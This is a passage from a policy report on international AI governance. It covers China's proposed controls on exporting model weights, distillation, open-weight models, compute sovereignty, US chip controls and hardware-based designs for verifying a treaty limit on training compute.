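On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed their own export control on weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would need a licence if it met any of three tests: training compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten. (Press accounts differ on whether the rule would apply only to models trained on data that China classes as "important".)

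No Chinese model released by late October appears to have reached 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest took about a fifth of that. But four exceed two trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, so the parameter threshold would have more effect at first. It is well matched to Chinese developers' mixture-of-experts designs, which combine a huge number of parameters with fairly little training compute. Officials can also check the parameter count from the file alone, but a developer could avoid the threshold just as easily by stopping at 1.9 trillion. The top-ten test would still apply to such a model. That test is very broad because the draft doesn't specify a ranking and accepts high places for popularity or training efficiency as well as for ability.

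Under China's proposed controls, putting a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that using the model to answer foreign customers' questions over the internet would not. Lutnick's letter did nearly the reverse, blocking foreigners' access to models that had never left Anthropic's servers. If both approaches became permanent, a company working in both countries would face two definitions of an export.

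The draft exempts weights that are already public, and the government promises simple procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. So it would not end Chinese open-weight releases. But it could let officials decide whether to allow each large release, and they could become stricter later. Thorbecke reads the draft similarly in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*.

Comments on the draft were due by 15 November, but exporters already have to register transfers of the listed technologies. Developers have started to adjust. According to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Alibaba released its latest flagship model without weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced their new models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

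### Multilateral export controls

The American and Chinese measures are both national. The main multilateral arrangement for civilian technology with military uses is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members include the United States and Russia but not China. Members agree on a common control list, and each licenses exports under its own law. The list appears to have no entry for model weights. The closest may be a 2013 entry on software specially designed to create or control "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences. A general-purpose model is not specially designed for that purpose, although a version fine-tuned only to break into networks might qualify.

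The members could add an entry for weights, but they decide by consensus, and Russia is unlikely to help rivals that have sanctioned it for years. Even if they added one, the arrangement excludes software and technology in the public domain. The American regulations and the Chinese draft have similar exemptions, so none of the three would cover published weights.

### Distillation: copying ability without the file

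Distillation can pass on a model's abilities without any transfer of weights, because the student model needs only the teacher's answers. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each come to about 8 gigabytes of text, which a buyer could spread over thousands of accounts. The copy is imperfect, but the buyer avoids much of the research behind the original. Developers routinely distil their own models, so a rule against distillation would have to distinguish authorised from unauthorised copying.

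In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. China's Ministry of Commerce responded the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). Such accusations are difficult to prove from the finished model alone, because its weights contain no list of the texts it was trained on. People also post chatbots' answers online, so a model can come to resemble another even if its developer never queried that model directly.

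For now the companies do most of the enforcement. They can ban accounts, and in October Anthropic stopped users from editing the history of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning step by step. Zhou (2026) describes this measure in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* and notes that by mid-October the United States had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its Entity List over distillation. American companies need a licence to supply firms on that list. In July, some additions had seemed certain to Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*.

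Distillation also matters for the dispute over remote access, because Commerce could argue that customers can copy a model by questioning it, so giving them access amounts to releasing it. Harvard Law Review replies that engineers can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the regulations don't treat showing that version to a foreigner as an export. This comparison may understate the problem, since distillation is probably a more practical way to copy a product than reconstructing source code. That is a good reason for Congress to change the law, but it doesn't show that existing law covers remote access.

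### Open weights in international talks

Any control on closed weights achieves less if an open model with similar abilities soon appears. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated from an index of test results that open models matched the best closed ones after about three months on average. The researchers Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper also put the delay at "a few months" in The Wire China (2026), and The Straits Times reports that Chinese developers narrowed the gap in the summer of 2026. If the delay is still about three months, the June suspension lasted a fifth of that time.

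Epoch's estimate is more than a year old, and an average across many tests is weak evidence about a particular danger. An open model might match a closed one in mathematics after two months and in hacking after ten. Developers can also tune their models for well-known tests, which would make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is.

For countries without frontier developers, the main attraction of open weights is independence. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes their choice as between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese models. The June suspension made the American systems look risky, because customers everywhere lost a service over a dispute in Washington. A country that runs a downloaded model on its own machines can't be cut off this way. Publishing weights is dangerous because nobody can take them back, but that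 also makes a published model dependable. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the suspension gave Chinese open-weight developers a boost. The legal site Lawfare notes that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model the next day, and that Rio de Janeiro's city government published one a day later. Both must have been in preparation beforehand, so the suspension can't have caused the releases, but it gave them useful publicity.

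Open weights give their users only limited independence. A two-trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, needs at least 15 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it. Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised equipment with which Chinese telecoms companies once entered poorer countries. The weights are free, but everything else needed to use them costs money, and much of it comes from the same suppliers. Users also depend on a foreign developer being willing to publish the next version, which may soon require a licence from Beijing.

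Opponents of open weights argue that safeguards can be removed once a model's weights are published. Loke and Casper cite research in which people with a small computing budget retrained open models for harmful biological or cyber tasks. According to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike reported in October 2026 that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. The report doesn't by itself show that the model made the attacks possible, since the hackers might have been able to carry them out with other tools.

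Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* replies that customers can sometimes fine-tune closed models to remove their safeguards too. But the developer of a closed model can watch for this and end the customer's access. The article's second argument, that a ban needn't be perfect to be useful, is better. A ban on publishing the most dangerous models could greatly reduce the number of people who have them, provided it took effect before publication and applied in every country with a developer able to build such models.

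This last condition brings the issue into international talks, where governments have mostly avoided it. UN members promote open models as a way to share AI more widely, and the members of the World AI Cooperation Organization have agreed to build an open-source ecosystem. Governments that rely on such models will want to know what they would get in exchange for giving them up.

### Could the United States and China start with open weights?

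Loke and Casper propose that the two countries make open-weight models their first subject of practical cooperation. Anyone can download these models, so researchers in either country can check them against a standard without trusting the other side. Both governments want their open models to succeed, and a serious incident could turn the public in both countries against these models. They suggest starting with a working group of technical and policy experts, which could later agree on standards for high-risk open models and perhaps on red lines for closed ones.

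Suppose the American and Chinese governments agreed that developers should not publish a model that could complete five of ten specified network attacks after $10,000 of further training. Laboratories in Washington and Beijing could each download a newly published model, retrain it, run the attacks and compare results. Both governments would know within weeks whether the model broke the rule, without sending inspectors.

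Another government inspecting an open model's published weights could not learn from them how much compute the developer had used or what stronger models it was keeping to itself. A model that passed inspection could still turn out to be dangerous once somebody found a better way to retrain it. The bigger weakness is that the government could inspect the weights without trusting the developer only after publication, when it is too late to prevent the harm. Before publication, an open model's weights are as secret as a closed model's, so the government would have to rely on the developer's word or get access to its servers.

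Inspecting models after release could still give governments a reason to test them properly beforehand. Each government would have its own developers' models tested before release, and the other would repeat the test once the weights were public. If one government had let a dangerous model through, the other would find out. The proposal is therefore better at building the governments' confidence in each other's testing than at keeping dangerous weights off the internet.

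The burden would also be uneven, because a limit that applied only to published models would not affect the leading closed developers in the United States. Chinese companies' models account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main Western site for open models, and Chinese officials value open weights partly because they reduce the effect of American chip controls. Loke and Casper acknowledge that either side may be tempted to use safety standards against the other. China's October draft somewhat reduces this obstacle, since it suggests that Beijing has its own reasons to be careful about what Chinese companies publish.

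Both countries have begun testing open models separately. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested DeepSeek's models, and a Chinese think tank with government links has examined 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. The two countries could start by running each other's tests on the same published model, which each could download without the other's permission.

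## Compute sovereignty and access to computing power

A government needs chips to run a model, even one that it can download for free, and most governments have few of their own. Many politicians therefore want compute sovereignty, but they use the term for different situations, such as hosting a data centre that a foreign company runs or owning a supercomputer whose chips only a foreign company can replace.

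### Three levels of sovereignty

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguishes three levels: how much AI compute a country has on its territory, the nationality of the data centres' owners, and the nationality of the companies that supply the accelerators (specialised AI chips).

The French government, for example, owns Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris. In 2024 it spent about $44 million on an upgrade that included 1,456 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024).

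1. **Territory.** The machine is in France, so French law applies to it and French officials can enter the building. The same would be true of an American cloud company's data centre in Paris.
2. **Operator.** Because the state owns Jean Zay, it can decide which researchers and start-ups get time on it. It would have less control over the American company's data centre, since the United States also claims authority over what its companies do abroad and can order them to hand over data wherever they store it.
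3. **Chips.** Nvidia is American and has its chips made in Taiwan. France can keep using the chips it has, but it needs Washington's consent, or at least its inaction, to buy newer ones.

France is therefore sovereign over Jean Zay at the first two levels and dependent at the third, while it is sovereign over the American data centre in Paris only at the first. The size of the machine matters too. If each of Jean Zay's new chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40% of that speed in practice, together they could do about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, half the amount at which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

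Hawkins and her colleagues examined nine public cloud companies with about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of connected data centres. Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries had AI accelerators (other accounts of the study give 32 or 34 countries). Only 24 of the countries had chips suitable for training, while the other nine could only run finished models. Brazil was the only country in South America with any public AI compute, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

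The EU had 27 AI-equipped regions on its territory, compared with 26 in the United States and 22 in China. But American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. Non-European companies therefore ran at least 21 of the EU's 27 regions. Only the United States and China had their own accelerator suppliers, and American companies supplied over 95% of accelerators, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*.

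The census leaves out smaller local providers and state supercomputers such as Jean Zay. It also counts a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with 100,000. The researchers had little choice but to weight regions equally, because cloud companies treat the number of chips in each one as highly confidential, as TIME noted in reporting on an earlier version of the study.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to correct for size by weighting data centres by investment. They collected public information on 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, together worth $360 billion. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the value, and 56% of the value of projects described as being for AI. Domestic operators accounted for 11% of the value. The figures are rough because the researchers could not identify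 an operator for 36% of the value, Chinese projects are probably undercounted, and the collection ended in 2024. Still, they support the point about France that building a data centre at home does not by itself remove it from another government's reach.

### The UN Panel's figures

According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States had 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%.

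The Panel sorted the machines by location, so an American company's cluster in Malaysia counts towards the 10%, and the share that other countries control must be smaller. The count also covers only known machines. China has reportedly stopped submitting its supercomputers to the main public ranking, so its true share may be higher than 15%. The figures leave out smaller clusters, which matter more to a university in a poor country than the 500 largest.

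The table shows how much the answer depends on what researchers count.

| Measure | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-equipped cloud regions, by location | 20% | 17% | 64% |
| AI-equipped cloud regions, by nationality of operator | 66% | 30% | 5% |
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, by location | 75% | 15% | 10% |

The first two rows cover the nine cloud companies in the census and add up to 101% because of rounding. Ministers can cite the first row to show that compute is spreading, or the second or third to argue for funding a national programme.

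None of the three measures shows who uses the machines. The World Bank points out that compute is easy to trade across borders. A start-up in Nairobi can rent chips in Virginia, for example. The Decoder describes Kenyan companies that work at night because overseas capacity is cheaper then. Renting gives them access but no say over the price or whether the supplier will still serve them next year.

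### National programmes

The EU's largest plan is for AI gigafactories, which the European Commission describes as sites with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Its InvestAI programme is meant to make €20 billion available for up to five of them, according to Deloitte. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest covering 16 member states, which shows demand for the money but adds no computing capacity. The gigafactories would greatly strengthen Europe's position on territory and probably on ownership. They would do little at the third level unless Europe also developed a competitive chip, since Nvidia would be the obvious supplier.

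India has relied more on subsidy than on state ownership. In March 2024 the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about ₹10,372 crore ($1.25 billion) over five years for compute and other purposes. It planned to provide at least 10,000 chips. Private companies buy and run the chips, and the government pays part of the price when researchers and start-ups rent them. By the end of 2025 the government counted about 38,000 chips in the scheme, nearly four times the target. Subsidizing rentals is probably the quickest way to give people access, but it leaves the government with less control over the machines than France has over Jean Zay.

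Smaller countries have started with single machines. Denmark's Gefion supercomputer, with 1,528 H100 chips, cost about $100 million. Chavez writes that the foundation that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk paid 85% and the government paid the rest. Deloitte predicted that governments and companies would commit more than $100 billion to sovereign AI compute in 2026. It also predicted that the share of AI compute managed by companies from outside the United States and China would double from 10% to 20% by 2030, which would leave American and Chinese companies managing 80%.

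Much of this money goes to the suppliers that governments want to depend on less. Nvidia expected to sell $20 billion worth of chips for sovereign data centres in 2025. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examines what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell as AI sovereignty. Buyers gain more control over their data and where a model runs. But a country that builds its software around Nvidia's chips would find it expensive to switch to Intel or AMD, according to CIO Dive's account of the study. OpenAI's offer brings frontier models closer without giving the buyer control of the underlying systems.

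### American chip controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It still bars Nvidia's two newest families, Blackwell and Rubin. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider applications for the older H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales to China may not exceed half of what the supplier ships to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the US government collects a 25% tariff as they pass through the country.

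By 11 May BIS had approved licences for 879,868 chips, according to a House committee report summarised in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026). Tencent's share was 150,000, Alibaba's 75,000 and Baidu's 43,000. On the same assumptions as for Jean Zay, Baidu's chips alone could do about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, more than it appears to have taken to train any Chinese model released by late October.

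Most of the licensed chips never reached their buyers. About 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia told investors on 17 November that it had stopped shipping these products to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. China was giving up compute in the short term to become less dependent at the third level. Few other countries could do the same, because most have no chips of their own to use instead.

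*BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) recounts that Chinese companies could not buy the best chips but could apparently rent them in other countries, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The same limit applies to access for companies from Macau and 21 other countries, including Russia and Iran.

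TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The limit therefore equals about 750 such chips, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also reports. The limit restricts how much computing power a customer can use at once, but not for how long. A Chinese company that rented 750 chips for a year could still do almost 10²⁵ FLOP without a licence. It could not rent 750 more in another data centre for the same training run, because data centres that share a workload count as one.

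The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad, so the dependence at the third level continues after the sale. A data centre operator needs American permission to start providing this much computing power to a Chinese company, even if the operator has no other connection with the United States (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Existing providers have 90 days, until mid-February, to obtain a licence (Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026)). France, for example, would probably need American approval to lend a Chinese laboratory more than about half of Jean Zay's H100s.

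A second part of the rule affects who owns data centres. Chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, but companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. BIS cites the risk that chips will be diverted to China, and it may well trust American companies more, but the rule still favours foreign ownership in countries that are trying to build up their own operators. Malaysia has responded by using its powers over its own territory, and its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

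The rule raises the same legal doubt about remote access as the Anthropic order did. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked authority over remote access. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered rented chips. The November rule also formally repealed the January 2025 framework, which the Trump administration had never enforced.

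Gulf states get American chips on negotiated terms. The United Arab Emirates excluded Chinese technology in return for products from Nvidia and Microsoft, The Decoder reports. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. Countries in the region still need licences under the new rule, which restores earlier requirements for their country groups, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). These deals are the closest thing to an international agreement on compute with enforceable conditions, although the United States wrote the conditions and can change them.

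### Supply-chain groupings and proposals to share compute

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of friendly governments seeking secure supplies of minerals, chips and other parts of the AI supply chain. Japan, South Korea and Britain joined at the start, and India followed in February 2026. The founding declaration is political and neither guarantees members chips nor limits how many they may have. Membership doesn't guarantee easy access to chips either. Singapore was among the first to join but now needs licences under the November rule.

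At the UN, Guterres has set a target of $3 billion for his proposed Global Fund for AI, which would pay for skills and data as well as computing power. The UN Panel thinks such a fund may help, but the target does not commit anyone to contribute. Even the full sum would be modest. If all of it went to machines like Gefion, at the price Denmark paid, it would buy 30 of them. Together they would have about 46,000 chips, slightly more than BIS licensed for Baidu alone.

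Regional schemes are more advanced where a common budget already exists. EU countries jointly pay for supercomputers through EuroHPC and share the computing time. In 2024 the EU offered up to about $1 billion to expand them for AI, and participating countries were to contribute up to the same amount. Chatham House recommends "compute coalitions" of this kind and gives Brazil's national plan as another example, because it supports 100 research projects with Latin American and African partners. In Africa the most concrete project is commercial. Cassava Technologies plans five data centres with support from Nvidia and Google, and will charge in local currencies so that customers don't need dollars. The company estimates that it will meet only a fraction of the continent's needs.

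Sharing can also fail for practical reasons. If ten countries pay equally for one machine, they have to agree on where to put it, and only the host gains the first level of sovereignty, because only its courts and police have authority over the machine. If the host needs more computing power during an emergency, the other nine have only a contract to protect their share. The EU can manage this because its members already share a court. A looser coalition would need at least a clear rule for dividing computing power in a shortage.

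### Why access is easier to discuss than limits

Summit declarations and UN texts describe compute mostly as something countries lack, because most of the governments behind them have no large AI clusters to limit. Promises of access also benefit suppliers, because countries that receive money for compute will spend much of it on American or Chinese chips. The UN Panel points out that wider access would open new markets.

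A limit on computing power would fall mainly on the two countries with 90% of the largest machines' computing power, and both would have to consent. Its design would also cause disputes with other countries. If negotiators froze each country's computing power at its present level, the United States would keep its 75% share, and a country with no AI supercomputer would be agreeing never to build one. An equal cap for every country would avoid this, but a cap low enough to restrict the United States would force it to switch off machines it had already paid for. A cap on individual training runs would be fairer to countries that are catching up, since none of them is near the frontier, but they may suspect that it will later become a reason to deny them chips.

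They have some reason for this suspicion, because the compute limits they know are export controls that the United States imposes on others and not on itself. China's Ministry of Commerce promised unspecified "countermeasures" to the November rule, as The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports. To a delegate from a country on the new licensing list, a proposal to limit compute will sound like another export control, even if it is meant to prevent an accident with a frontier model.

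Negotiators could offer chips to countries that accept safety rules, as Belfield has proposed. The Gulf arrangements suggest that governments will accept conditions in return for chips, but the known conditions concern security and keeping the hardware away from China, so they do not show that governments will accept limits on what they train. The offer would also have little effect on the United States, which already has the chips, or on China, which has left hundreds of thousands of them in Hong Kong.

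### Fragmentation and the capacity to govern

Critics of sovereign compute worry that it will split the world into systems with incompatible rules. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* argues that a country can have sovereign AI without a sovereign cloud, and objects that some governments now demand full operational control or majority local ownership, which goes well beyond local data centres and strong security. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act, for example, sets four tiers of sovereignty, with stricter rules on European ownership and location for more sensitive uses.

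Fragmentation could also make a compute limit harder to negotiate. If American companies really operate about half of the data centre capacity outside the United States, the US government could require them to report large training runs there without anyone else's agreement. Richardson and colleagues consider this power useful for governing AI internationally. It weakens as data centres move to local operators, and a limit would then need the cooperation of more governments. But this argument assumes that the US government would use the power for safety. So far it has used its control over compute mainly to keep chips from China, and other governments may reasonably prefer not to depend on its intentions.

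Supporters reply that a state can't govern what it can't examine. The UN Panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. *Programmable Sovereignty* goes further, arguing that a government's rules have little force if a foreign supplier can respond by withdrawing a service the country can't replace. It therefore recommends that countries pool a deliberately small amount of compute as a fallback. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 was a mild version of this problem. A hospital that depended on one of them would have needed another model and somewhere to run it.

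Testing a model takes far less compute than training one. The trillion-parameter model described earlier uses 49 billion parameters for each token. If evaluators gave it 1,000 difficult tasks and let it write a million tokens on each, the test would take about 10²⁰ FLOP. Sixteen H200 chips could do that in under a day, even at a tenth of their maximum speed. A national testing laboratory could manage with a few hundred chips, which a small country could afford or share with its neighbours. The laboratory would probably have more difficulty hiring staff, and it would still need developers' permission to test closed models.

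The need for capacity is therefore a good argument for modest public compute, but a much weaker one for gigafactories, which governments have to justify on economic or strategic grounds. Fragmentation is also a more serious worry with gigafactories, because they could train frontier models. A few hundred chips in each of 50 countries would hardly complicate a future limit, but if ten more countries each had 100,000 chips, all ten would have to be persuaded to accept the limit and then inspected.

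## How a compute limit between states could be verified

Countries that agreed to limit training would each want to know whether the others were complying. No government appears to have published a plan for checking this, so the detailed designs come from researchers. Most of these designs rely on the hardware, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and few companies can make them.

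### A draft treaty that bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has warned for years that AI could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards superintelligence until developers know how to build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

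The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would leave training runs below 10²² FLOP alone. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors would monitor them. The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so no company could train on that scale again. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much compute produces a dangerous model, and because better methods will make a future 10²⁴ FLOP model more capable than today's.

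The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to universities and mid-sized companies as well as OpenAI. Other rules would restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council in charge of the treaty. MIRI's *Summary* lists fifteen articles, including articles on procedures for disputes, amendments and withdrawal.

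Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, hurting industry and financial markets, and leaking some sensitive information. They accept these losses because they think the alternative may be extinction. Someone who considers that risk tiny will think the losses far too great, however much verification improves.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development slightly before this draft, when there had been few attempts to write such a treaty.

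### Designs borrowed from nuclear agreements

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology. Belfield would apply the same bargain to chips through two institutions that grow in stages.

An International AI Agency would begin by testing frontier models, building on the existing network of AI safety institutes. Later it would monitor whether countries met common standards and try out inspections of data centres. A Secure Chips Agreement would support the agency by barring exports of advanced chips to countries without a certified system of regulation. The agreement would start with a registry that gives each chip a unique number, then add random audits, and later add features built into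 the chips. Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods because many production steps depend on one to three companies, while each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

Belfield would allow very large training runs under supervision, which companies would find easier to accept than MIRI's ban. But his inspectors would have a harder job, because they would have to tell an approved run of 10²⁶ FLOP from an unapproved one in a similar building, whereas any run of that size would breach MIRI's treaty.

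Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare a non-proliferation regime, a regime based on verification, and an international monopoly on advanced AI. They conclude that it is too soon to say which is most feasible.

In November 2026, the legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly argued for a US–China arrangement. Just Security's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) proposes constraints on both the development and the deployment of frontier AI that states could verify, report and have independently audited. The proposal is broader than a compute cap because it covers deployment. Verifying it would also require other evidence, because a count of chips cannot show whether a company released a model with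 the agreed safeguards.

### How many chips inspectors would be looking for

Suppose a chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about what an H100 delivers at 40% of its top speed. It does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, for example 32,000 chips running for 90 days. The table repeats the calculation for lower thresholds, using MIRI's price for H100s and assuming that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment.

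| Training compute | Chip-days | Chips for a 90-day run | Cost of the chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.9 million | 32,000 | $1 billion | 45 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 290,000 | 3,200 | $100 million | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29,000 | 320 | $10 million | 450 kilowatts |
| 10²² FLOP | 290 | 3 | $100,000 | 4.5 kilowatts |

A site for the run in the first row needs a large grid connection and a cooling plant visible in satellite images. The run in the second row would fit into an ordinary commercial data centre. The one in the third would use about as much electricity as a large supermarket, and a set of three chips could not be detected from the air.

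A developer can also use fewer chips for longer. About 800 chips could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in a year. Fewer chips are needed if they are faster, so a treaty has to measure computing capacity by performance rather than by number of chips, as MIRI does with "H100-equivalents".

MIRI's limit of 16 chips suits its upper threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP much better than its lower one of 10²² FLOP, above which approval is required. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the upper threshold, which would hardly be worthwhile, but only 18 days to reach the lower one. A small company could therefore exceed the lower threshold without approval on chips it may legally keep unmonitored, and inspectors would probably never know.

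### Declaring the chips and confirming the count

Verification would start with a register in which each state lists its AI chips, their owners and their locations. Governments could set this up now, since it needs only a law and a database. But it would reveal chip counts that cloud companies keep secret, and a military could use it to choose targets.

Many governments could not fill in the register accurately today. *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a game-theory study by the American research organisation RAND, argues that a state cannot prove its compliance to a rival if even its own officials cannot see what its AI industry is doing. Trade records alone would be misleading, because most of the chips the United States licensed for Chinese buyers never reached them.

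The other states then have to check the register. Scher and colleagues propose combining supply-chain records, owners' reports, power consumption data, intelligence and tips from whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because inspectors can follow them from a few factories. Chips already sold are harder to track because they are scattered around the world and some have passed through several owners.

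The lower the threshold, the more accurate the count of chips has to be. If a country declares a million chips and the true number is 3% higher, the undeclared chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 90 days. An error of 0.3% would be enough for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, or 0.03% for 10²⁴, but no customs service keeps records that accurate.

Chips could help by reporting roughly where they are. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key that its owner cannot extract, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a correct reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, so it could be in Malaysia but not in Hong Kong. A slow reply proves less, because a busy network also causes delays.

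This check reveals little beyond a chip's region, so companies and armies should find it easier to accept than a visit. Its main weakness is the key, which someone with a laboratory and enough time may be able to extract or copy. Belfield puts such features after the registry and the audits, and expects inspectors to check that nobody has tampered with them.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

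A registered chip may be idle, answering customers' questions or training a new model. Idleness is the easiest of these to check. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit wrote an influential early proposal for monitoring training through chips. In one part of the proposal, as Belfield describes it, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to solve it in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is being used for.

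Suppose a data centre reports 10,000 idle chips but is secretly using 320 of them to train a model. If the auditor sends puzzles to 100 randomly chosen chips, the chance of reaching at least one of the 320 is 1 − 0.968¹⁰⁰, or about 96%. Repeating the check every day would make it nearly impossible to hide a 90-day run this way. Random checks therefore work very well for registered chips, but they don't cover chips missing from the register.

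Most chips in a commercial data centre are busy, so auditors have to distinguish training from ordinary use (inference). When thousands of chips train one model together, they regularly share corrections to all its parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that is about 200 gigabytes each time, whereas an answer to a customer may take up 8 kilobytes. Auditors could therefore often distinguish training from inference with a device that measures only the volume and timing of the traffic between chips, without reading its contents.

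Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and serving customers less clear, because chips generating a model's practice answers look like chips serving customers. Developers are also learning to train with less communication. Traffic patterns are therefore useful for choosing which data centres to examine more closely, but they would not convince a suspicious rival by themselves.

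Another approach is to make chips that are unsuitable for training AI models. More than two dozen researchers proposed in October 2026 that factories stop producing training-capable chips for about ten years and make "inference-only" chips instead. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher and one of the researchers, explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that such chips would restrict certain operations needed for training. Manufacturers could also configure them to run only approved models.

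With these chips, inspectors would not need to read anybody's logs, which makes the idea attractive to companies that want to protect confidential information. But manufacturers would first have to redesign their products, and the millions of training-capable chips already in data centres would still need monitoring. An approved-model list would also give whoever maintained it considerable power over which models people may run.

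### Checking reports against samples

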